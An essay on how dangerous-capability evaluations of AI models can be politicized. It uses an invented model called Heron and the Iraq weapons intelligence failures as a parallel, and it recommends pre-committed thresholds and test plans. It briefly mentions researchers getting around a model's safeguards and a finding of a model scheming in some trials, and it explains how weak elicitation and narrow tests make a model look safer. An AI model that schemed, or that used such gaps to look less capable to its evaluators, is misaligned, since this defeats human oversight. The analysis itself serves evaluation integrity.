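# Protecting dangerous-capability evaluations from decisions that have already been made

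## What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides, and who wants which answer

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon or break into computer networks. AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models, mostly before release, and some governments run their own. The practice is young. The first company rules linking test results to safety measures appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published some, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is the evaluation group that first proposed the idea.)

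Most of these rules depend on a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's own rules or the law call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI, for instance, has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. Applying words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" takes a lot of judgment, and the people who apply them often work for someone who prefers one answer.

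### From test result to release decision

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI Security Institute of its first year, lists several kinds of test. Evaluators can ask the model questions and have software grade the answers. They can let it act on its own with tools, often in "capture the flag" exercises, where it has to find a hidden item on a target computer. They can also ask specialists to probe it by hand, or compare how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using ordinary internet search.

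An invented case shows what happens to the results after an evaluation. A company has trained a model called Heron and plans to start selling it on the first of next month. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can take over a mid-sized firm's network without help from a skilled human. Evaluators give Heron 60 capture-the-flag tasks, and it solves 48. They then have it attack a simulated company network ten times, and it gains full control three times.

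An assessor must now judge how dangerous Heron is. This written judgment, the assessment, draws on the test results and other evidence, and the assessor has to decide how to interpret them. Heron succeeded in three of ten attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts produce at least one success about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The simulated network had no security staff watching it, so Heron probably looks stronger than it would against a well-run bank. The evaluators also had only nine days, so it may look weaker than it would in the hands of a patient criminal. The assessor concludes, with moderate confidence, that Heron can probably take over a mid-sized network that nobody is actively guarding.

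The next step is the determination, the official statement that a model has or has not reached a threshold. It leaves out the assessor's "probably", and somebody has to settle whether the company's rule meant guarded or unguarded networks. The last step is the release decision, the choice to deploy, restrict or hold back the model. This is the only step where benefits may count as well as risks. Heron would help security teams find the holes in their own systems, so the company might sell it to everyone, limit it to vetted security firms, or keep it in house.

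A success in a fair test shows that Heron has the capability, but a failure may only show that nobody tried hard enough to make it succeed. Evaluators call that effort elicitation. It includes steps such as giving the model better tools or prompts, or training it further on the kind of task in question. The AI Security Institute wrote in that early account that its methods fell far short of the most a well-motivated actor could get out of a model, and that the science was too immature to certify any system as safe.

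### Accepting a risk and changing a finding

Suppose the assessors conclude that Heron has crossed the threshold. The chief executive reads the assessment and replies that the finding stands and the risk is real, but that hospitals and banks need the model to find their weak points before somebody else does. The company will therefore release it to them on the first, with extra monitoring. This decision leaves the finding intact, though plenty of people might call it reckless and it might even break the company's published rules. The board can read the finding, a regulator can ask about it, and if Heron is used in a break-in six months later, there is a record of who accepted the risk.

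Suppose instead that the same executive, for the same reasons, phones the head of the assessment team and asks for the determination to read "not reached". Heron goes to the same customers on the same day, but nobody later in the process knows that there was a risk to accept. The stronger safeguards never come into force, because the rules require them only when the finding is "reached". Unlike the first case, this is politicization, which means bending an assessment toward a conclusion that someone wants for reasons other than the evidence, whether political or commercial.

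The term comes from arguments over government intelligence, where the distinction has been used for decades. Davis, in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, counts an assessment as politicized if the analyst deliberately distorts facts and judgments to support or oppose a policy. He also includes conspicuously poor work that produces a similar distortion, even if nobody intended it. That second criterion is rather broad. Carelessness that serves no one's wishes is better called bad work, though it can be hard for an outsider to distinguish from politicization.

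Davis is just as firm that leaders may change the question, ask analysts to recheck their assumptions, and order further studies. They may also make the final judgment themselves on matters that nobody can know for certain. So an executive who asks whether the evaluators tried Heron against a guarded network is doing the job properly. But the same request can also be a way to press for a preferred answer. Davis describes officials raising the standard of proof for unwelcome conclusions; one told an analyst that his evidence would not secure a murder conviction. Officials can also lower the standard by insisting that a lack of evidence for a threat does not rule it out. A single demand for more work therefore reveals little about an executive's motives, but sending back every "reached" and never a "not reached" would reveal more.

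An override, a decision by someone senior to set aside an assessor's finding, can be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on what the record preserves. Suppose the assessors found that a threshold had been reached, but an executive decided it had not, reading it as covering only guarded networks. Others can argue about who was right only if the record includes the assessors' finding as well as the executive's decision.

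As a side effect, strict rules give an executive who is determined to ship a reason to undermine the finding. If a company has promised not to release any model above a threshold until it has dealt with the risk, its leaders cannot simply accept the risk without publicly breaking that promise.

### How a preferred conclusion gets in

Phoning the head of the team is the crudest method, and it is risky because a direct order leaves a witness. Choosing the staff is less conspicuous. The company can give the cyber assessment to someone known to think such fears are overblown, and move the previous assessor to other work, without anyone editing the report. In the extreme case, the person who wants a particular answer is in charge of producing it. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, gives the example of Yuri Andropov, who in 1979 ran the KGB and also sat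 on the Politburo as it made policy on Afghanistan. The KGB supplied intelligence that suited his preference for intervention, and the Soviet army invaded. A product chief who signs determinations on the company's own models has a similar dual role on a smaller scale.

Whoever chooses the question for an evaluation can also come close to determining the answer. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Evaluators have to narrow the question somehow, and leaders are entitled to a say in how. The assessment becomes distorted when someone draws a broad conclusion from a narrow test, for example that Heron poses no serious cyber risk because it failed at one type of attack.

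Time limits have a similar effect. At the institute, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The deepest examinations, with full expert probing and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks, so a launch date nine days away rules them out even if nobody forbids them. Short deadlines also tend to bias results toward "not reached", because less elicitation usually makes a model look weaker. (Errors in the other direction occur too, for example when evaluators tune a model on the tasks they later score it on.) Davis observed that contested issues tend to bring both more requests and shorter deadlines, which is the opposite of what careful work needs.

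An honest assessment can still mislead if someone publishes only selected parts of it. Heron's maker could truthfully announce that the model failed in seven attempts out of ten, but leave out how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success. People in Washington call this cherry-picking, and critics accused the British and American governments of doing it with intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

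Shading that nobody orders is the hardest kind to catch. An assessor who has seen a colleague passed over after an unwelcome report might soften "probably" to "possibly" before sending the draft up. Warner distinguishes between pressure from above and this kind of shading from below, which officers may do to please their superiors or help their careers. They may also do it out of conviction. In the late 1960s CIA economists wrongly insisted, despite mounting signs to the contrary, that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. The CIA's historian later interviewed the participants and found that some had believed the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse. An AI evaluator who thinks that the whole industry should slow down, or that it is the victim of a panic, faces the same temptation to shade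 findings. Warner says that nobody knows how often intelligence officers give in to it, and there is no better figure for AI evaluators.

### Who gains from which answer

Most of the obvious pressure is to answer "not dangerous". Heron has a launch date, a rival may launch first, and investors have heard a revenue forecast. What happened to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests what a developer could lose if the answer is "dangerous". On June 12, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic said this forced it to take both down for everyone. According to Anthropic's account in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.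 Fable 5 returned on June 30, but Mythos 5 came back only for a group of American organizations that the government had approved.

Governments that see themselves in an AI race have their own reasons to prefer a finding that a model is safe to release. A federal tester who found a leading American model too dangerous to release would be reporting to the Trump administration. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs his science and technology council, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

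But developers and evaluators can also benefit from a finding that a model is dangerous. A model that can break into networks is impressive, and Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results to advertise what their systems can do. Such results also bring evaluators attention. A finding that a model schemes in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as a finding of 50%, so there is little reward for measuring more carefully. Leicht also points out that some funders of evaluation groups fund the policy organizations that campaign for more evaluations. Fear of blame may give evaluators another reason to report danger. Henry Kissinger complained that CIA analysts on Vietnam could suffer badly for a hopeful forecast that proved wrong, but risked little with a gloomy one. Similarly, an evaluator who clears a model that later causes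 a disaster will be remembered for it longer than one who raises a false alarm.

In 2026 this became a public dispute. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be courting public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, such as the military use of AI. In effect, she was objecting to the whole industry's choice of question. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook went further, saying that the biggest companies were using safety to build a "moat"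 against smaller competitors and to please investors before going public, according to another version of the same story, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is an expensive step if the aim was publicity. A narrower dispute followed in October, when a federal safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see its published proposals in legislative form, and that it had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded and objected to the company circulating such a template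 at all.

The accusers disagree about what the interest is. Rolfes thought the warnings attracted investors, while the Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained that they ought to repel them. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which Moreno asked how Anthropic's chief executive could invite Americans to buy shares while warning that the product might lead to their extinction. Anthropic's conduct doesn't settle whether the warnings attract or repel investors. According to the timeline in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), in the first half of 2026 the company weakened its safety pledge, withheld its strongest model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model anyway and filed to go public.

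These are also accusations about speeches, essays and lobbying. A company may profit both from saying that AI in general is dangerous and from finding that the model it wants to sell is not. Having a motive to reach a finding also does not make the finding false. Warner notes that politicians have used the charge of politicization to gain an advantage in policy disputes, so the charge needs evidence as much as the finding does.

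### Who decides in late 2026

In most cases, developers write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and make the release decision. METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025 and found that nine included capability thresholds and nine included conditions for halting deployment. Only seven addressed elicitation, the step that matters most to a finding that a model has not reached a threshold.

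The US government's role is less clear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, already evaluates some companies' models. An executive order created a review of up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June. Within a week the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic's models anyway, and by the end of the month OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the testers were meant to look for.

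Leicht wrote some time before these events, when no jurisdiction required a model to pass specified tests before release. He worried that everyone was getting used to alarming results with no consequences. American states have since acted, mainly by requiring disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, but it lets them choose the thresholds. Outside checks are only beginning. They can range from an audit of paperwork to an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access inside a developer comparable to an employee's. Under the audit laws California passed in September, the state has until January 2029 to set up its register of auditors (Xinhua,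 *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

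## How the decision for war shaped the Iraq weapons assessments

Governments were assessing others' dangerous capabilities long before anyone tested AI models for them, and investigators have sometimes read the drafts afterward. In the best-documented case, Iraq in 2002, American and British leaders were already moving toward an invasion while their intelligence services were still judging whether Iraq had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

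The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on September 24, 2002. A week later the American intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment, and on October 11 the Senate voted to authorize force. The invasion began in March 2003, and searchers never found the stockpiles.

Four official inquiries later examined the Iraq weapons assessments. The two American inquiries found no analyst who had been ordered to change a judgment, but the serious errors made Iraq look more dangerous, as the case for war required. Most of the pressure on AI developers is to find that their models are not dangerous, but very little in the Iraq case depends on the direction of the pressure.

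### An estimate in three weeks

The public case for war began before the intelligence agencies had finished their estimate of Iraq's weapons. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, Vice President Dick Cheney had stated that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The White House had not asked for an estimate, but Democratic senators began requesting one on September 9 because they would soon have to vote on the war.

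The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) shows how quickly the estimate was drafted. Work began by September 12. To save time, the officials in charge assembled a draft from older papers and circulated it on September 23. They held one all-day meeting on September 25 and had the final text approved and printed on October 1. An Energy Department analyst said the process normally takes four to six months, with several meetings and "a little bit of blood on the floor". This estimate had no peer review and no panel of outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it thought outsiders would only have supplied an "amen chorus".

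The committee concluded that the rush explained some minor inaccuracies but none of the fundamental flaws. That is probably right about the estimate's conclusions, since most analysts said their "bottom line" would have been the same, but it is less convincing about how certain the estimate sounded. Several analysts named wording they would have fixed with more time. Two at the CIA wanted the flat statement that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons to begin with "we judge" or "we assess". A State Department analyst who disagreed with the judgment on Iraqi drones said he didn't join the Air Force's written dissent because of the rush.

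Warner suggests that opponents of the war were using the estimate too. He hypothesizes that the senators may have asked for it hoping to find material to use against the president, though the coming vote on war was reason enough to ask. After a secret briefing on October 2, Democrats got the CIA to clear a few sentences for release and gave them to the press, which reported that the agency seemed to contradict the White House.

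The assessment written in those three weeks was much firmer than earlier ones. In December 2000 the agencies had put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 tons or less and had seen no sign of large-scale production since the 1991 Gulf War. By October 2002 they thought the stockpile was at least 100 tons and possibly 500, with much of it added in the past year.

Much of the increase was based on a tanker truck seen at an Iraqi ammunition depot in imagery from the spring of 2002. The old chemical weapons program had used trucks of that type for decontamination. Analysts inferred from the truck that Iraq might be moving chemical munitions, and they inferred new production and a bigger stockpile from the movement. The Senate committee called this "layering", meaning that analysts based each judgment on an earlier one without accounting for the earlier one's uncertainty. If each of three such steps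 has a 70% chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the chance that all three are right is about 34% (0.7³). A State Department analyst later pointed out that the vehicle could also have been a water truck, there in case of fire.

### The aluminum tubes

In early 2001, U.S. intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. They can also serve as the bodies of artillery rockets. On April 10, 2001, the CIA judged that the tubes had little use except in enrichment. The next day the Energy Department, where the government's nuclear experts worked, judged that Iraq more likely wanted them for conventional weapons.

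There was good evidence that the tubes were for rockets. In 1996 Iraq had declared tubes for an 81-millimeter rocket that were made of the same alloy, with the same diameter and the same 3.3-millimeter walls. The CIA chart in the estimate compared centrifuge designs but left out the rocket. It also listed walls of up to 2.8 millimeters for a design by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe. Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who told them the walls in his design were no thicker than 1 millimeter.

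A centrifuge of this kind has to spin at about 90,000 revolutions per minute continuously for years. In January 2003 the CIA reported five spin tests, including one in which a tube held that speed for two hours. The Energy Department questioned the report, and the CIA issued a correction in May, after the war had started. There had been 31 tests. Only one tube had spun at 90,000 rpm with no apparent damage, and it did so for 65 minutes. Three more went somewhat faster and deformed, the fastest at 100,100 rpm. An Energy Department analyst compared the CIA's reasoning to revving a car briefly to 6,500 rpm and concluding that it could cross the country at that engine speed. The department wanted tubes that could survive about 20% above working speed, or roughly 108,000 rpm.

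The CIA had not invited the Energy Department to take part in testing the tubes. When the Senate committee's staff asked why, the agency's centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove", and added that the CIA had paid for the testing. The agency also hired contractors to study the tubes. They saw only the CIA's material, spoke to nobody at the Energy Department and finished in a day.

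The estimate attributed the nuclear interpretation of the tubes to "most agencies". Four agencies had analysts who weighed every kind of evidence, and they split two against two on the tubes. The majority came from counting two more agencies whose main work was intercepting communications and taking satellite pictures. But the Energy Department still thought, based on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for that compelling.

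The CIA adopted its view of the tubes five months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the later push for war can't explain where that view came from. It can help explain why the agency defended the view so hard.

### Curveball and the 45-minute claim

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who had fled to Germany. He claimed to have worked on a project to build seven mobile factories for biological weapons. His German debriefers passed their reports to the Americans, who had no regular access to him. American analysts relied largely on his story when they judged in the estimate that most parts of Iraq's biological weapons program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

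Only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, met Curveball before the invasion. Curveball had a terrible hangover when they met in May 2000. The official also learned that Curveball's handlers were trying to establish whether he was who he said he was. The Senate committee found that the CIA kept important information about his reliability from most of the biological weapons analysts at other agencies.

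In early February 2003 the same official read a draft of the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was about to give at the United Nations. Curveball was the first of its four sources on the mobile factories. Another was a defector about whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a "fabrication notice" nine months earlier. The official e-mailed his objections, and the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that the "Powers That Be" probably weren't much interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about, though he conceded they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The two men met that evening. Powell gave the speech the next day with Curveball's claims in it.

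The deputy chief told the committee that nobody had pressured him. He said he had inferred from reading *The Washington Post* that war was coming, and he thought his superiors already knew about the doubts. If he was telling the truth, he treated the objection as unimportant without any policymaker intervening, because he had concluded from a newspaper that the answer no longer mattered. In 2011 Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

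Britain's best-known error was the September dossier's claim that Iraq could use some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. British assessors thought the underlying report referred to battlefield munitions, such as shells, but the dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers reported that British bases in Cyprus were within range. Brian Jones, a senior specialist in British defence intelligence, had objected in writing that the draft stated its claims too firmly. An inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, later found the 45-minute claim unclear and said it should not have appeared in that form, according to PBS (2004).

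President Bush repeated the 45-minute claim in his radio address on September 28, citing the British government, three days before his own intelligence agencies completed their estimate.

### Where the doubts dropped out

The American assessment lost its careful wording in stages, beginning inside the classified document. The sentence that Baghdad "has" chemical weapons appeared only in the key judgments, the summary at the front. The official responsible for the chemical section called it a summation. One State Department analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the summary.

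The next loss came on October 4, when the CIA director, George Tenet, released a public white paper. A committee of senior officials from the White House and the departments had asked for that paper back in May, four months before any senator requested an estimate. Its drafters ended up using a declassified version of the estimate's key judgments. The Senate committee set the two texts side by side, and the main differences were these:

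| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological program | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Aluminum tubes | Names the Energy Department as doubting the nuclear explanation | "Some" specialists doubt it |
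| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that they are mainly for chemical or biological attack | No mention of the Air Force's view |
| Targets for biological weapons | No mention of the United States in this judgment | "Potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

Some of these changes have innocent explanations. The official overseeing the paper told his staff to avoid "we" because nobody had decided which part of the government would publish it, so readers wouldn't know who "we" were. He said this was purely a matter of style. But the committee found that a 1998 white paper had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials also said they left out the names of dissenting agencies to avoid giving Iraq a believable cover story. That makes some sense for the tubes, but it does not explain the added words about the American homeland.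 The committee's leading Democrats wrote that the agencies had been unable to explain those words at all.

The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia gave the advice about "we". Paul Pillar held that post at the time and has since said publicly that he regrets his part in the white paper.

The public version also left out the agencies' judgment that Iraq was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future, but likely to if Saddam Hussein believed that an American attack threatened his survival. This judgment mattered a good deal to the vote. Tenet cleared it and other sentences for release only after senators pressed him.

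Politicians were even more certain. On September 8 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on television that the tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programs. On September 26, while the estimate was still in draft, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that Iraq had the weapons and that "There isn't any debate about it." So the analysts at the coordination meeting that week were working on a question their government had already answered in public.

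### What each inquiry looked at

The Senate committee spent a year reviewing the quality of the intelligence, interviewed more than 200 people and published its report in July 2004. It found that most of the estimate's major key judgments overstated the evidence or lacked support in it. The committee blamed "group think" among analysts and managers, who had long presumed that Iraq had active programs and so took ambiguous evidence as proof of them and the absence of evidence as proof of concealment. The people who ran spies had instructions to find out how many such weapons Iraq had and where they were, but not whether it had any.

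The committee reported unanimously that it had found no evidence that anyone tried to coerce analysts, or that any analyst changed a judgment for political reasons. Its Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, had appealed at least nine times for people to come forward. But *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the members disagreed about whether analysts had been pressured. The Democrats saw ample evidence of pressure in the public statements and repeated questions from the White House and the Pentagon. Jessica Mathews (2004), president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the finding left a "huge contradiction hanging in midair", because the committee gave no other explanation for why the judgments had all grown more dire in 2002.

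The committee had also agreed to postpone the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence. Tomes (2015), in *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, describes the delay as a political compromise between the parties. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, by then the committee's chairman, answered the question in June 2008, saying the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent".

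Tony Blair appointed Butler's inquiry, which took five months and also reported in July 2004. In the extracts in Fox News' *Raw Data*, Butler says that Britain had few human sources in Iraq and that postwar checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of them. He found that the dossier may have left readers thinking there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" behind it than there was. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" but not beyond, and no politician had deliberately distorted it. Butler blamed no individual, but he wanted future chairmen of Britain's assessment committee to be "demonstrably beyond influence". Blair told Parliament the day the report came out that he fully accepted its conclusions (Hansard, 2004).

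President Bush appointed the next inquiry, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. In March 2005 they told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. They too found that no analyst had changed a judgment because of political pressure, but thought it hard to deny that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism. They had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

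Only Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry, which reported in July 2016 after seven years, could examine the policy and the intelligence together. Chilcot found that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But Blair's foreword said it was "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and Chilcot thought the intelligence chiefs should have told Blair plainly that they had not established this beyond doubt. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* identifies the relationship between the government and its intelligence services as the point of critical failure.

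### Pressure or honest error

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that analysts would have reached much the same view without any pressure. Saddam Hussein had hidden such weapons before, had used chemical ones, and kept obstructing inspectors even though this did his country great harm. The obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, also believed he had weapons programs. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably wouldn't have changed their conclusion.

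The Senate record gives him a good deal of support. The State Department's intelligence bureau was willing to dissent on nuclear weapons, but no agency dissented on chemical weapons. Analysts also faced the most pressure over whether Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda, rather than over weapons. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization said the "hammering" over Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Pentagon policy staff attended a drafting meeting in August 2002 to object to the text on terrorism. The analysts made some changes but kept their main judgment that there was no proof of joint operations. If pressure were the main cause of the errors, the worst errors should have been in the assessments of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda.

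Those who think the decision for war shaped the assessments can reply that analysts resisted on al-Qaeda because they disagreed with the policymakers, whereas on weapons they already leaned the same way. An analyst who half believes a claim will stick with it without being pressured if nothing prompts a second look. Analysts had an obvious reason to look again after United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The inspectors found no sign of biological weapons work at a vaccine institute the estimate had named, and found that the tubes were consistent with use in rockets. The CIA responded by suggesting that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. Groupthink could explain that response, but so could the awkwardness of withdrawing a finding while an army was on its way to the Gulf.

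Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) predicts that leaders will pressure intelligence agencies after publicly committing to a disputed policy, when they need to win over important domestic groups that oppose it. Until then, they can tolerate or ignore a vague or unwelcome assessment. Afterward, an assessment that doesn't support the policy embarrasses them, while a supportive one helps persuade doubters because people assume the agencies know secrets. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Curlee, a former CIA analyst, calls this the "oversell" dynamic and treats Iraq as the textbook case of cherry-picking.

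Rovner's timing fits Iraq fairly well, since the firm language appeared in the autumn of 2002, after Cheney and others had committed the administration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) relies on the same shift and concludes that it "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. That seems about right, since the agencies also had some new evidence in 2002, the satellite pictures of trucks, though it was poor.

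Pillar, who saw the process from inside, argued in a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts felt strong pressure in one direction. Officials kept asking for material that would support the case and showed little interest in what might follow an invasion. Pillar writes as a participant defending his colleagues as well as a scholar, but he conceded that the belief in Iraq's weapons was widely shared, including by the Clinton administration. He and Jervis therefore disagree less about what analysts believed than about why they stated it so firmly and never rechecked it.

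In May 2005 *The Sunday Times* published the minutes of a meeting Blair held at Downing Street on July 23, 2002. They record Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, reporting after talks in Washington that war now seemed inevitable there and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Critics of the war read "fixed" as "rigged", while others argued that in British usage it could mean "arranged" or "attached". Tenet wrote in his memoir that Dearlove later told him he had been misquoted, and that his complaint was about the undisciplined way people around Cheney used intelligence, not about anyone falsifying it. The minutes are good evidence that a well-placed visitor thought in July 2002 that the policy was shaping the intelligence, but they give only a secondhand account of how, and they don't identify any judgment that anyone altered.

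### Signs an assessor could look for

Inquiries are good at finding evidence such as an edited draft, a missing footnote, a test with no outside experts or an e-mail sent the night before a speech. They are much worse at finding pressure that people absorbed without comment, partly because investigators have to ask those people about it. Roberts made one of his appeals to the analysts at a closed hearing where senior intelligence officials were also present. One man, from the State Department, stood up, but he described pressure over Cuba, not Iraq. He said an under secretary had berated him over changes to a speech and later tried to have him moved to other work. Other analysts complained informally to retired colleagues who were reviewing the intelligence for the CIA, but the reviewers would not give the Senate committee their names. A senior military analyst told the committee's staff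 that everyone "generally" understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilians would welcome, but when asked, he could not give an example of a judgment this had changed.

Some people also keep quiet about much cruder interference. Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005 when, she recalls, an American general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He was due to brief the president an hour later. She printed the new version, and described this in an article 21 years later.

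Investigators can also check whether the errors all ran in the same direction. The Democrats on the Senate committee thought it "no coincidence" that they did. If five errors were independent and each was equally likely to exaggerate or understate the threat, the chance that all five would exaggerate it would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the errors on Iraq were not independent, because most of them followed from one assumption, that Iraq was hiding weapons. A one-sided pattern is strong evidence of bias, but investigators can't tell from it whether the bias came from the White House or from the analysts' own memories of 1991.

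An AI assessor has an advantage over all these investigators because the assessment is still going on. For Heron, the invented model with a launch date, the simplest check is to compare drafts. If "can probably take over an unguarded network" in an early draft has become "has limited offensive ability" in the public version, somebody should be able to point to the test that justified the change. If nobody can, the change was based on something other than the evidence.

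The spin tests are a reason to ask how many runs there were in all, who chose the ones in the report, and whether the specialists most likely to disagree had a chance to see the setup. A claim that "most evaluators agree" should come with a count of how many of them tested the capability in question. Another useful question is what result would have changed the team's mind. The analysts assessing Iraq took missing evidence as a sign of concealment, so no inspection could have reassured them. A team has the same problem if it blames every failed attack on weak elicitation or dismisses every success as a fluke of the test environment.

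The assessor could also record the date the company announced the launch, since Rovner's theory implies that the pressure should grow from then on. Objections raised after that date deserve a written answer, especially when the first reply is that the release will happen anyway.

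## Fixing the threshold and the test plan before the results

The CIA and the Energy Department never agreed beforehand on what an aluminum tube had to do to pass a spin test, so they argued about it after the test. Evaluators can avoid that kind of argument through pre-commitment, which means recording the question, the method and the decision rule before anyone knows the results. A chief executive can still release a dangerous model, but pre-commitment makes it harder to do so by quietly changing what counts as dangerous.

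### What to write down before testing

The plan starts with a question specific enough for a test to answer, such as "Can Heron take full control of a mid-sized firm's unguarded network without help from a skilled human?" "Is Heron a cyber risk?" is too vague. Writing down the specific question makes the company choose between guarded and unguarded networks before anyone knows which choice would let the launch go ahead.

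Next, the company sets a numerical threshold. Suppose it decides that Heron reaches the threshold by gaining full control in 2 or more of 60 attempts. Any such number is a little arbitrary, but one set in March can't have been chosen to fit a result from April. The number should also be low, since an attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate is only 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is still about 64%, so a threshold of success in half the attempts would be far too high.

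The plan also has to name the exact version of the model. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and they may test it with some safeguards switched off, so "we tested Heron" could mean several things. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, is a good example of the precision needed. It covers one underlying OpenAI model in several configurations, from full production safeguards to none against biological misuse. The production versions always refused a set of requests about evading screening, while an early version without its classifiers, the separate programs that catch dangerous requests, rarely refused them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that a finding apply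 only to the version tested, and that evaluators reassess when the developer deploys an update.

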